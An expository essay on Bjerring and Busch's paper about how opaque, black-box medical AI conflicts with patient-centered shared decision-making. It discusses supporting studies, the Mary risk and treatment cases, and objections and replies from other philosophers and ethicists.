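# Bjerring and Busch's "Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making" (2021)

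## The paper and the ideas it starts from

In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, of Aarhus University in Denmark, ask what happens to the conversation between doctor and patient when the doctor relies on an AI system whose recommendations nobody can explain. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the manuscript in December 2018, accepted it a year later and published it online on 8 January 2020. The paper then appeared in volume 34 (2021), pages 349–371, so citations give either year.

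Bjerring and Busch expect AI systems to become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors in at least some fields. They hold that doctors will then have a duty, other things being equal, to follow these systems' recommendations. But many of the best systems will be black boxes, meaning that nobody will be able to explain why they recommend what they do. A doctor who follows one will have no reasons to give the patient (in the paper's example, an imagined woman named Mary), and without reasons the two cannot reach an informed decision together.

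Bjerring and Busch describe this conflict but do not resolve it. They mention three possible responses without defending any of them: allowing only transparent systems in medicine, hoping that research on explainable AI catches up, or giving up some of the ideal of deciding together for the sake of accuracy. The same trade-off between accuracy and understanding is the subject of *Algorithmic Decision Making*, a wider project for which the Carlsberg Foundation gave Bjerring about 3.8 million Danish kroner in 2020.

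### Why a deep learning network counts as a black box

The paper's main example of a black box is the deep learning network, which is a large mathematical function made of many small ones. Its units sit in layers. An input layer takes in the data, such as the pixels of a scan or the entries in a patient's record; an output layer delivers the result; and a stack of hidden layers lies in between. A unit typically multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

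output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. The output becomes one of the inputs to the next layer.

Developers give the network examples with known answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to those answers. In the process, the hidden units come to represent features of the data that no programmer specified. In a network for images, the early layers tend to represent simple features like edges, and later layers represent more abstract combinations.

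For contrast, Bjerring and Busch describe an expert system, an older kind of AI program. A knowledge engineer interviews specialists and watches them work, then puts what they know into a knowledge base and how they reason into an inference engine, which in simple cases is a long list of if-then rules. For example, a rule might say that if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then test for meningitis. When the program recommends the test, a doctor can ideally retrace the rules that led to it, and they will make sense because they follow inferences that doctors actually make.

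A trained network leaves no such trail. Its designers never put medical principles into it, so anyone who wants an explanation has to look for one in the finished network. The formula above doesn't help, because it is the same for each network. The weights determine whether a network recognises tumours or reads retinas, and there may be millions of them. An engineer can print out every weight, but according to Bjerring and Busch, nobody can turn the printout into a reason why this patient got this result. Software might shorten the list by grouping the features into clusters, but nothing guarantees that a cluster would match any human concept.

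Bjerring and Busch define a black-box AI system as one whose inputs we can control and whose outputs we can observe, but for which we have no explanation of why a given input leads to a given output. Black-box medicine, a term they take from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, is medical practice in which such systems play an essential role in decisions. The systems assist a practitioner (the paper's word for the doctor or other clinician who advises the patient), who still examines the patient and talks with them. The definition excludes medicine that uses only transparent AI.

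A system can be a black box in this sense even if its design is published and its error rate is well measured. A practitioner can therefore have excellent grounds for trusting the output, namely the system's record, without knowing how the system arrived at it. She then lacks medical understanding, which usually comes from knowing a cause or a mechanism. An individual practitioner may not know the mechanism behind a diagnosis, but she normally expects that some specialist does.

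### The duty to follow a better source

Bjerring and Busch describe an epistemic obligation, which is an obligation about what to conclude. If a practitioner knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is, she should treat it as an expert and match her verdict to its own. A good record is enough for this obligation to apply.

They argue for this by analogy. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan ought to adopt the opinion an MRI specialist would form, because the specialist knows more about the field, diagnoses more reliably and makes better predictions from the image. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in all these respects, the specialist has the same reasons to defer to the system.

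The step is hard to reject if those three qualities are all that makes deference reasonable. But a specialist can also say what on the scan led her to her opinion, and a general practitioner can call her and ask. Bjerring and Busch leave this ability out of the case for deferring and bring it up only later, as what the patient loses. Someone who thinks it belongs among the grounds for deference will find the duty weaker than Bjerring and Busch do.

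Bjerring and Busch accept that the duty to follow an AI system can be outweighed. Clinical judgment may involve practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, in which case a practitioner might sometimes be right to depart from a system that is better on paper. Patients may also have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment, which the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended. A conflict with the patient's values may also excuse a practitioner from following the system. Bjerring and Busch note these possible exceptions but proceed as though the duty holds. They also write that practitioners in black-box medicine are not "bound" to follow the system. This seems to contradict the duty unless one reads it as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, rather than as an enforced rule.

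Bjerring and Busch also assume that AI systems outperform practitioners. They list reasons to doubt the studies of their day: other researchers had trouble reproducing results, the field lacked standard measures of performance, and no rule required developers to publish the situations in which their systems failed. They call these problems "childhood diseases" and suppose they have been resolved. Their argument therefore concerns what would follow if practitioners had machines that really were better. By July 2025 Bjerring was less tentative about the technology, and described it in the Constructive Institute's *Huge Potential, Big Dilemmas* (2025) as "already reality".

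### The results behind the assumption

To make the assumption plausible, Bjerring and Busch cited several then-recent results. In two of them, the machine outperformed specific kinds of specialist, but both results support the assumption less strongly than the figures suggest.

The smaller one concerns brain scans. When a lesion grows after radiotherapy for a brain tumour, it may be the tumour coming back or tissue killed by the radiation, and the treatments are very different. The researchers explained in an interview, *Computer Bests Neuroradiologists in Distinguishing Tumor Recurrence From Radiation Necrosis*, that only surgery can settle the question for certain, at considerable risk to the patient. In *Computer-Extracted Texture Features to Distinguish Cerebral Radionecrosis from Recurrent Brain Tumors*, Tiwari, Prasanna and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on 43 cases and tested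 it on 15 others. It was right on 12 of them, while two expert neuroradiologists given the same images were right on 7 and 8.

With 15 cases, a lead of four or five could be luck, and Tiwari and colleagues presented the work as a feasibility study. A review article, *Machine learning and glioma imaging biomarkers*, gives an accuracy of 0.91 (ten out of eleven) for patients with glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain. Accuracy was 0.5 (two out of four), no better than chance, for patients whose cancer had spread to the brain from elsewhere.

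The larger result comes from *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018), in which De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues built a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently to refer the patient, on a four-level scale from "observation only" to "urgent". They tested it on 997 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, using the patients' later records to determine the correct referral. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same cases. The system's error rate was 5.5%, and the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. De Fauw and colleagues called this performance comparable because, by their test, any error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% was statistically indistinguishable from the system's. The system made significantly fewer errors than the other six experts.

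In that comparison the experts saw only the scan, as the system did. In a separate session they also had a photograph of the back of the eye and the patient's notes, which is closer to how they work. Five of the eight then came near the system's performance, while three remained significantly worse. Bjerring and Busch report this in a footnote and warn that the study does not show that deep learning outperforms clinicians in general. They respond by stipulating that the systems they have in mind will have more information than any human expert. This avoids the objection but leaves their argument with less support from the evidence.

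The study also gives an idea of how serious the problems called "childhood diseases" can be. When De Fauw and colleagues fed their system scans from another manufacturer's machine, it got 46.6% of the referrals wrong. After they retrained one part of the system on scans from that machine, the error rate fell to 3.4%.

Neither system fits the paper's picture of a black box very well, either. Tiwari and colleagues used a support vector machine, a method that finds a boundary between two classes, and it worked from five image features selected out of 119. They suggested that some of these features corresponded to a soap-bubble pattern sometimes visible in radiation-damaged tissue. De Fauw and colleagues designed their system with the black-box problem in mind and split it into two networks. The first converts the scan into a map of tissue types that a clinician can check, and the second uses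 the map to make a recommendation. The second is still a deep network, and so still opaque. But when the team trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, its error rate was also 5.5%, so including the readable map had not made the system less accurate.

Bjerring and Busch also cite a skin-cancer classifier that was an ordinary deep network, but it only matched dermatologists. Their evidence from the 2010s thus includes machines that did better than some experts and machines that nobody could explain, but no clear case of a machine that fits both descriptions.

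### Patient-centered medicine and "shared mind"

The other side of the conflict is patient-centered medicine. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, made it one of six aims for good care in 2001. Bjerring and Busch concede that the idea is vague, but they draw two ideals from it.

In patient-centered medicine, practitioners should treat patients as persons, whose values, beliefs and circumstances affect their health. When a man dies of lung cancer, the depression or unemployment that kept him smoking and drinking may explain his death better than the cancer does. Practitioners should also treat patients as equal partners in decisions. They should listen to what patients want, take account of what they know, and fit information to their concerns instead of reciting facts and figures. The practitioner becomes more of a guide than an authority, and curing the disease is not necessarily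 the goal if the patient cares more about something else. Bjerring and Busch support this approach by citing studies that report better health outcomes, more satisfied patients and lower costs, and by appealing to the ethical demand to respect autonomy. They acknowledge that they are describing an ideal and that patients differ in how much they want to be involved, but they assume for the sake of argument that the patient wants a say.

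The second ideal leads to a phrase that much of the paper depends on, "shared information, shared deliberation, and shared mind". Epstein, Fiscella and colleagues (2010) used it in *Why the Nation Needs a Policy Push on Patient-Centered Health Care* to describe what clinicians and patients should work towards. Bjerring and Busch take shared mind to be a state in which both parties understand what the symptoms are and how they bear on diagnosis and treatment, so that the patient can make an informed decision.

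Epstein and his co-authors used "shared mind" a little differently, to mean a consensus on an approach to care that goes beyond informed consent, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary of their article. Ronald Epstein, a professor of family medicine, described it in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Physician-patient collaboration strategies* (2010) as an idea that "comes out of the dialogue that neither of us completely owns". He added that simple cases do not need it, and that doctors have to select what they tell patients because patients cannot take in everything. In *Shared Mind* (2011), Epstein and Street widened the term further to include new ideas and perspectives that emerge when people share thoughts, feelings and intentions.

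The difference affects how much damage an unexplained recommendation can do. Epstein's example of a hard decision is whether to try another course of chemotherapy that has about a 5% chance of helping. A doctor and a patient could talk that through, work out what the patient wants from the time that remains, and reach a shared decision, even if neither could explain why the chance is 5%. They would then have reached shared mind as Epstein describes it, but they would still be missing part of it on Bjerring and Busch's stricter reading, which requires a common understanding of how the illness relates to the options.

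## The argument that unexplained AI prevents shared decisions

Bjerring and Busch need the stricter reading of shared mind, because their argument depends on what a patient has to understand before she can decide. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Other things being equal, a practitioner ought to match his verdict to that of an AI system he knows to be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than he is.
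2. If the system is a black box, nobody can explain why it gave the recommendation it did. A practitioner who follows it therefore cannot explain his own recommendation to the patient.
3. A patient can decide autonomously and rationally only if she can make sense of the relevant medical information and use it to pursue her own health goals.
4. So a practitioner who does his duty by following a black-box system cannot put the patient in a position to make an informed decision, which is what patient-centered medicine asks of him.

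Premise 3 comes from an article on consent to surgery by Bernat and Peterson, who require that patients can make sense of the information "presented" to them. Bjerring and Busch apply this requirement to information that nobody can present, because it is buried in a network. A patient who hears the odds, and hears that no one knows the reasons for them, may understand everything she has been told. The argument therefore works only if she must also understand the reasons behind a recommendation. The paper relies on two imagined cases to make this assumption plausible.

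Kerasidou and Kerasidou's *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025) disputes premise 1. It cites Bjerring and Busch as defenders of a duty to defer and argues that accuracy is not enough to create one. Following Dylan Mirek Popowicz, Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that doctors have authority because they have mastered a method of inquiry and can use it to show a patient what counts as a good reason for believing something. On this view, even a very accurate machine learning system is only a useful tool, because it finds correlations rather than the causes medicine looks for. That would weaken the duty but leave most of the problem in place. A practitioner would still be foolish to ignore a figure he knows is better than his own estimate, and once the figure influences his advice, his explanation has the same gap.

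### Mary's risk and Mary's treatment

In the first case, developers have trained a deep learning network to estimate a person's risk of a highly aggressive type of breast cancer. The network has access to millions of patient records and research articles, and the features it has extracted involve hundreds of patient variables. It is far more accurate than any human expert. But the correlations it has found surprise the medical community, and they involve so many variables that researchers can hardly speculate about a biological cause or test the predictions in a controlled experiment. Mary's practitioner examines her, asks about her body and circumstances, and enters the answers into the network, which puts her risk at 92%. He accepts the figure, as his duty requires, and gives her the bad news.

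Mary will want to know why her risk is so high. Her practitioner can tell her that the system has an excellent record. In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch give an example of what he could add: the system has somehow reliably determined, from a complex analysis of data about people who share many characteristics with her, that she is in significant danger, "yet, I don't understand how and why it does it". They doubt that most people would find this even minimally informative. A post-hoc explanation might not help much. It might show that 1,237 variables, with particular values connected in particular ways, produced the figure, but Bjerring and Busch think it is far from clear what even scientists could do with that.

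Mary's question could be about what in her body or her life is putting her in danger, or about how the network arrived at 92%. If the network were perfectly readable, her practitioner could tell her which inputs raised her score, but inputs that predict a cancer need not cause it. Some of what Mary doesn't know is also unknown to medicine, whatever tool her practitioner uses.

The case also ends before Mary has anything to decide. In the second case, she has to choose a treatment, and a similar network ranks the options for her type of cancer by their likelihood of success. It rates treatment X, the surgical removal of both breasts, as far more likely to succeed than chemotherapy (Y) or hormone treatment (Z), but Mary strongly prefers Z.

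Mary's practitioner can tell her the treatment options, along with the likelihood of success and side effects of each, and discuss their advantages and drawbacks with her. He cannot tell her why X scored so high or Z so low, because the cancer is poorly understood and the network's output doesn't include reasons. Bjerring and Busch hold that Mary is entitled to a reasonably informative answer before she makes a life-altering decision. Without one, they write, she is "arguably" missing a crucial element of understanding.

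The paper does not say what Mary would do with the answer, but it could affect her decision. Suppose Z scored badly because many women in the data stopped taking the hormone drugs when the side effects became unpleasant. If Mary is determined to keep taking them, she can reasonably hope for better odds than the network gives her. But if Z scored badly because tumours like hers do not respond to hormones, her determination would not improve her odds. Mary would have reason to decide differently in these two cases, but she could not tell which one applied to her without knowing why Z scored badly.

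Other writers think patients need much less. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, which answers Bjerring and Busch directly, argues that patients need justification and not explanation, because what matters to them is a treatment's effect on their well-being and autonomy, not how it produces that effect. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation of a model can provide much of the kind of explainability that autonomy requires. For many decisions this seems right. If Mary had no preference among the treatments and wanted only the best chance of survival, well-tested odds would be enough. But from validation she would learn only how often the network is right about patients in general, not whether the hormone drugs failed because women stopped taking them or because the tumours did not respond. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing where the reason for a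 recommendation could change the patient's choice. In other cases it is weaker than Bjerring and Busch suggest.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, doubts that opacity would prevent clinicians from answering basic questions of this kind, but he does not say how they would answer them. He argues more strongly that if a clinician can only cite the AI's output, then either the output played too large a part in the decision or the hospital should not have introduced the system. Bjerring and Busch could reply that the output plays such a large part because the practitioner is doing his duty. The disagreement then depends on premise 1, and on how much weight a practitioner should give to a source that is usually right but never gives reasons.

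### Can the practitioner still fit the advice to the person?

Patient-centered medicine also asks practitioners to treat patients as persons with their own values, and Bjerring and Busch think practitioners can still do so when they use black-box systems. They consider the worry that a person can't be reduced to data points. They say that deep questions about how to encode values in software would arise if these systems replaced practitioners and dealt with patients directly, but their paper is about systems that help practitioners make decisions. Mary can still discuss her values with her practitioner. If a system designed to eradicate disease recommends a treatment she cannot accept, her practitioner no longer has a duty to follow it, and the two of them can look for another treatment.

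Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, calls this the "man in the loop" argument and finds it surprisingly optimistic. To fit a recommendation to a patient, the physician has to understand both the patient's point of view and the rationale for the recommendation, and Bjerring and Busch themselves say that she cannot know the rationale. Stier adds that commercial interests and lack of time may remove her from the decision anyway. He offers this as a warning about one possible future, without empirical evidence. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) similarly argues that it is hard to see how clinicians in fertility clinics would challenge a black box's output, so in practice the system replaces their judgment.

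Stier's objection does not apply to every case. Mary needs no rationale to see that removing both breasts conflicts with her wish to keep them, and she can refuse the treatment for that reason alone. The difficulty arises when it is unclear whether the advice conflicts with the patient's values. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) give the example of Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months, until her granddaughter is born. An algorithm trained to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, recommends palliative care. Her physician, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy.

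Bob and Alice cannot tell why the algorithm recommended palliative care. It appears to be aiming at the wrong goal for Alice, which suggests that Bob should overrule it. But it may have made the recommendation because chemotherapy would cause her severe and lasting discomfort, in which case she might change her mind, or because chemotherapy might not keep her alive until the birth. Knowing what the developers trained the algorithm to maximise does not settle which explanation is true. Bob risks imposing a decision that does not fit Alice's values if he defers to the algorithm, but it is useless to them if he ignores it. A patient can always refuse a black box's advice, but she and her practitioner may not be able to tell whether refusing it serves her values.

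The ranking may also reflect value judgments. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warned that fixed and covert value judgments in systems such as IBM's Watson for Oncology could threaten shared decisions. The network in Mary's second case ranks treatments by "likelihood of success", but Bjerring and Busch do not say what counts as success. X may well deserve its place if success means that the cancer never returns, but the order might be different if it means a life Mary would be glad to have. Her practitioner could find out which definition the developers used without knowing how the network produced the ranking. This would remove part of the problem, though Alice's case suggests not all of it.

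### The statistical individual

In *Artificial intelligence and identity* (2024), Bjerring and Busch give an account that makes it harder to separate the patient's values from the system's opacity. They argue that machine learning algorithms represent each person as a "statistical individual". An algorithm stores a person as a list of values, one for each input, that together place her in a reference class of people with similar values. It then infers what else is probably true of her from what is true of that class. Their medical example is a patient who receives a risk score for testicular cancer because his attributes match a complex pattern in the data.

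People ordinarily understand themselves as living bodies that persist through time, as minds with connected memories and desires, and as the central characters of their life stories. Someone with a history of overdrafts may see them as the way he learned to handle money, while a credit-scoring algorithm treats them as signs that he will default.

Bjerring and Busch call a property "non-self-relatable" if a person would not expect to find it in the relevant part of her own autobiography. They take examples from ASTA, a discontinued Danish algorithm that estimated a person's risk of long-term unemployment. Its 50 inputs included the longitude of the person's home, whether she lived in an apartment, and the average time of day she met her caseworkers. Few people would mention any of these in the story of their working lives.

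The 2024 paper does not discuss patient-centered medicine again or withdraw any of the earlier paper's claims. Applied to Mary, though, its argument means that the conversation about her values starts from a figure for a class of people who resemble her in ways she may not see as relevant to her health. Her practitioner can still ask what she cares about, but he has no way to connect her answer to the 92%.

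The importance of this is less clear in medicine than in banking. Doctors have always put patients into reference classes, such as those based on age or family history. Many sound medical predictors, such as the level of a protein in the blood, would fail the autobiography test because hardly anyone would include them in their life story. Patients accept such predictors because someone can connect them to the disease. Bjerring and Busch allow that a property can become self-relatable once a person learns that it is important.

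The account also implies, though Bjerring and Busch do not say so, that a system can be open to inspection and still describe a patient in terms that mean nothing to her. Researchers could list ASTA's inputs, for example, but those inputs were alien to the people it assessed. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly argue that transparency shows how an algorithm arrived at its output, while a patient needs to know why the recommended treatment suits her, which may have nothing to do with how the algorithm reached it. They imagine a second AI system that would propose possible justifications for the first one's advice. The physician would check these against the medical facts, and the patient would check them against her values. The justifications would not have to describe what happened inside the first system, so it could remain a black box.

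### If the duty can give way to values, why not to understanding?

Bjerring and Busch make an exception to the practitioner's duty to follow the system when its advice conflicts with Mary's values. They do not say why there could not also be an exception when following the system would leave her without an explanation. If there were, her practitioner could instead recommend something he can explain, and his obligations would no longer conflict.

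The paper does not give a reason to treat the two situations differently, but there is one. The duty concerns what the practitioner should conclude. If Mary chooses Z because she wants to keep her breasts, he can help her get it while still agreeing with the network that X has the best odds. But if he sets the network aside so that Mary can understand him, he has to give her an estimate he believes is worse. Suppose his own examination suggests a risk of 20%, and he can explain every step. Mary would understand how he reached that estimate, but a poor estimate is no basis for an informed decision either.

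The doctor could, however, tell Mary what risk his examination suggests and why, then tell her that a far more reliable network puts the risk at 92% and that nobody knows why it gives that number. It is hard to see how adding this important information to what she would otherwise know could leave her less able to decide.

The patient loses the connection between the reasons she is given and the advice. The findings her practitioner can explain to her suggest a low risk, but he bases his recommendation on the network's output. Deliberating about those findings therefore doesn't address his grounds for advising her. Bjerring and Busch compare this to a special kind of "epistemic paternalism". The patient lacks information that it would be in her interest to have, but nobody is deliberately withholding it, and the practitioner lacks it too.

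So the conflict that remains is a trade-off, not a contradiction between two absolute duties. The better the network is compared with the practitioner, the more of his advice will rest on grounds that neither he nor Mary can examine. Bjerring and Busch similarly conclude that the more medicine becomes black-box medicine, the less it can keep of the patient-centered ideals. Mary might settle the trade-off herself by deciding that she cares more about accurate odds than about reasons, and her practitioner can tell her all she needs to know for that choice, including that no explanation exists. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* settles it the other way for all patients. It argues that physicians who use black boxes without understanding the reasons for their outputs compromise the care they owe, but Bjerring and Busch do not go that far.

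### Limits, evidence-based medicine and the options left open

Bjerring and Busch call their own cases "extreme". They expect many medical AI systems to be less opaque than Mary's network, and they use her case to make the tension easy to see. They assume a patient who wants a say and a system that only assists. They also suggest that opacity may matter most in primary and secondary care, where patients arguably make most of their informed decisions, and less in highly specialised care. They leave aside systems that advise patients with no human involved, though they note that a symptom checker and a mental health chatbot may raise different problems. They also set aside privacy and bias, but accept that these could affect how the conflict should be settled. Jensen and Bjerring's *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (2026) returns to breast cancer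 in a less hypothetical setting, with autonomy in screening as its case.

Bjerring and Busch extend their conclusion to evidence-based medicine, the movement to base decisions on the best available research, above all randomised trials and meta-analyses, instead of dogma or personal opinion. They cite a textbook by Straus and colleagues that defines evidence-based medicine as combining research with clinical expertise and the patient's "unique values" in shared decisions. They therefore reject the view that a system that took all the evidence into account would be the perfect form of evidence-based medicine. If that view were right, the argument about Mary would show that evidence-based medicine and patient-centered medicine conflict. On the textbook's definition, a black box creates the same problem for both approaches, and how serious the problem is for evidence-based medicine depends on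 how much weight it gives to shared decisions.

This extension adds no new argument, since it makes the patient-centered ideal part of evidence-based medicine by definition. The first Mary case raises a more direct difficulty, because its network relies on correlations that nobody can check in a controlled experiment, and evidence-based medicine ranks such evidence below trials. Researchers could get around this by testing the network as a whole, for example by randomly assigning patients to practitioners who do or do not use it. A good result would support relying on the network but would not answer Mary's question.

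One response that Bjerring and Busch leave open is to allow only transparent systems, which they say would raise no immediate problems of opacity. This would reduce accuracy if the best systems are also the least transparent, though the retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues involved no such trade-off. The ASTA example also suggests that readable inputs may not be enough for the patient. Bjerring and Busch accept that their conclusions should change if explainable AI one day shows what lies behind a network's predictions. Another response is to relax the patient-centered ideals, but they do not say which should go first. Mary's cases suggest that a practitioner could give up explaining the odds and still keep much of the rest, including the discussion of what Mary wants and her right to refuse.

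## Whether ordinary medicine is just as hard to explain

In their argument about Mary, Bjerring and Busch assume that practitioners can usually explain their advice when no AI system is involved. The philosopher Alex John London denied this in 2019. He argued that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine because little is known about underlying causes, and that the opacity of a powerful machine learning system is not radically different. Bjerring and Busch quote him at length because, if he is right, their problem is "old wine in new bottles".

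London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium, which has steadied patients' moods for decades although researchers still don't know why. Trials and experience justify these treatments. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that anyone who prefers a less accurate tool because they can understand how it reaches its results risks patients' health.

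A clear explanation can also be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. A surgeon of that period could have given a woman in Mary's position a clear reason for removing far more tissue than necessary.

### The blood test

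Bjerring and Busch first consider a practitioner who uses a new blood test. He knows that it is more reliable than the older ones, but not how it works or why it is better. He clearly ought to rely on it, and the same seems to apply to a black-box network. They answer that a specialist or researcher could explain the test if necessary, so medicine as a whole does not share the practitioner's ignorance, whereas nobody could explain the black-box system.

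This difference is real, but it may not change much for the patient. If her practitioner cannot explain the test and never calls the laboratory, she knows no more than Mary does. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, suggest that many patients probably do not care about the technical details of diagnostic machines. On the view they describe, what matters for consent is that somebody could explain those details. An available expert also makes the test safer, since a person who knows how it works is more likely to know when to distrust it. That benefits medicine in general, but it does not give this patient and her practitioner a shared understanding.

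Engineers can explain a network's design and training too, but not its individual outputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* discusses this problem as "inference opacity".

### The unexplained drug

Some treatments work for reasons no expert can explain. Bjerring and Busch imagine such a drug, which works better than the alternatives. The practitioner should prescribe it, although his evidence is purely correlational. They argue that he can still give the patient useful information: the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials, how the researchers established the effect, and how large it was. With these facts he can answer some of her "why" questions, or at least make a qualified guess.

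As it stands, this reply fails, because a trial of an AI tool could report the same things. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can compare a patient with the people whose data trained a black box, just as with the participants in a drug trial.

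DermAssist is a Google app for skin conditions. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports that only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the model behind it came from people with the darkest skin type, as did only one of the 4,146 used for validation. A patient with very dark skin who learned this would have good reason to doubt the app's results, even without knowing anything about the model's hidden layers.

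However, trial results may be less useful for AI than for drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that a drug's effect often carries over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. For example, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They respond that such failures reflect the quality of the system and its training data, and that explainable systems can fail in new settings too. That seems right, but it means Mary's practitioner would need results from clinics like his own.

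Berman Chan defends the difference better in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know why it works, but she knows she is prescribing it because her patient's moods are unstable and people like him improved in the trials. If a network chooses the treatment, she may know who was in the data, but she cannot tell which facts about her patient led to the choice. London's drug examples show that patients can manage without knowing how a treatment works, but not that they can manage without knowing why their doctor chose it for them.

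### What a well-tested score would tell Mary

Suppose researchers follow up the women the network has assessed and find that its scores are well calibrated, so that about 92 of every 100 women given a score of 92% develop the cancer. Mary's practitioner can tell her this without understanding the network. The practitioner can then answer some of her likely questions, such as how seriously to take the score and how often women with that score don't develop the cancer (about 8 times in 100). Knowing this also helps Mary decide whether to plan for an illness she will probably get.

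Mary can't learn from her 92% risk score why she is at risk, or whether she could reduce the risk. The score could also be an average across groups whose risks differ in a way that matters to her. Suppose that, of 100 women with her score, 50 have a 99% risk and 50 have an 85% risk. On average, 49.5 women in the first group and 42.5 in the second would develop the cancer, for a total of 92. The score is perfectly calibrated, but Mary would still learn something from knowing which group she was in. She might find out from an explanation of her score, but she might also find out from a further test that separated the two groups for reasons nobody understood.

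The number of women also matters. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* warns that predictions become less reliable as AI sorts patients into smaller groups. If only 25 women had received a score of 92%, and 23 of them had developed the cancer, the observed rate would match the score, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 99%. The practitioner could explain this uncertainty to Mary too.

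The unexplained drug leaves a similar gap in explanation. If 60 out of 100 patients in a trial improved, a patient among the other 40 still doesn't know why she did not.

### Variables that form no intelligible group

Bjerring and Busch also reply to London that doctors and patients understand the categories in a drug trial, while a network may rely on hundreds or thousands of variables that make no sense together. They imagine a mixture of educational level, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holiday trips to Italy. Mary would still not understand her risk even if her practitioner read her the whole list.

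This is their strongest reply, because a better trial report would not remove the difficulty. But it applies only to systems as opaque as Mary's, and we cannot always inspect the reasoning of human doctors either. As Kempt and colleagues point out, doctors use heuristics, shortcuts that save time by leaving out some information, and some of their insights are spontaneous. A doctor who has used a shortcut explains why she looked for certain evidence, but not how all the evidence supports her diagnosis.

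By that standard, Mary's practitioner gives the same kind of explanation when he tells her that he followed a network with a better record than his own. But Kempt and colleagues accept a higher standard for AI, and deny that this is a double standard. They argue that a doctor can take responsibility for a shortcut because she can choose it and abandon it if it seems to be failing. She may have no such choice about an AI system that produces the data she works from.

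Blackman and Veerapen add that in ordinary practice doctors diagnose idiopathic diseases, whose cause nobody knows, and make some diagnoses by ruling out other conditions. Nobody in the literature asks whether these patients can give informed consent, and Blackman and Veerapen suspect a double standard. But a doctor can usually tell such a patient what she found and what she ruled out. The patient then knows why the doctor reached the diagnosis, even if nobody knows why he is ill, whereas Mary knows neither.

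### Trust in the doctor and trust in the machine

Bjerring and Busch also argue that black-box medicine creates a new problem of trust. They assume that people are more likely to trust a prediction, and act on it, if someone can explain it. A practitioner who wants to follow a black-box system may then face a dilemma. He can recommend the treatment most likely to cure the patient, knowing that she may not trust the system enough to accept it, or one she will trust, knowing that the evidence favours the first. They think practitioners rarely face this choice in ordinary medicine.

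The dilemma is less serious if he can offer both treatments. Suppose treatment X cures 80% of the patients who accept it and Z cures 60%, but only half of patients will accept an unexplained X, while 90% will accept Z. If he recommends only X, he cures 40 patients out of 100, and if he recommends only Z, he cures 54. But if he recommends X and then offers Z to the 50 who refuse, 45 of them accept and 27 recover, for a total of 67 cured. The dilemma returns if recommending X makes the patient stop trusting him altogether. That seems most likely where trust is already fragile, as in disputes over whether to withdraw treatment that doctors consider futile. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a lack of transparency about what doctors expect and why they want to stop is a key cause of these disputes.

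In another of Bjerring and Busch's examples, a patient rejects a useful treatment because he has misunderstood it. Normally his practitioner can give him her scientific reasons. If she has none to give, she can still appeal to her authority as a medical expert, and he may accept the treatment because he trusts her as a person. Bjerring and Busch argue that this changes when her advice comes from a black-box system. The patient and practitioner both have excellent reasons to trust the system, but neither can explain it, so if he knows that she defers to it, he will tend to see the machine as the expert. He would have to trust it blindly, even though neural networks sometimes make mistakes that people find foolish, such as relying on a spurious correlation.

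These arguments are hard to reconcile. The dilemma arises only if the patient distrusts the machine, but a patient who sees the machine as the expert would presumably follow its advice, though the two arguments could concern different patients. Bjerring and Busch accept that much depends on what trust means. If it is a matter of reliability, patients may owe a network as much trust as they owe a human expert, but if it requires honesty and benevolence, they may not.

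The claim that practitioner and patient are in the same position also seems too strong. The practitioner can read the validation study, judge whether it covered people like her patient, and notice when the output does not fit what she sees in the examination room. The patient could reasonably trust her to do this, even though she cannot explain the output.

Bjerring and Busch take the term "epistemic paternalism" from the philosopher Alvin Goldman and apply it only loosely to black-box medicine. They do not expect a return to all-out paternalism, because patients' values still count. The term is awkward for a doctor who shares her patient's ignorance. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a clearer case of paternalism, in which a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years asks her to trust that he has picked the best option for her. He is right, and she has good reason to believe him.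 Muralidharan and colleagues still find this objectionable, because he has taken over her decision and has not engaged with her reasoning.

### Explanation, validation or justification?

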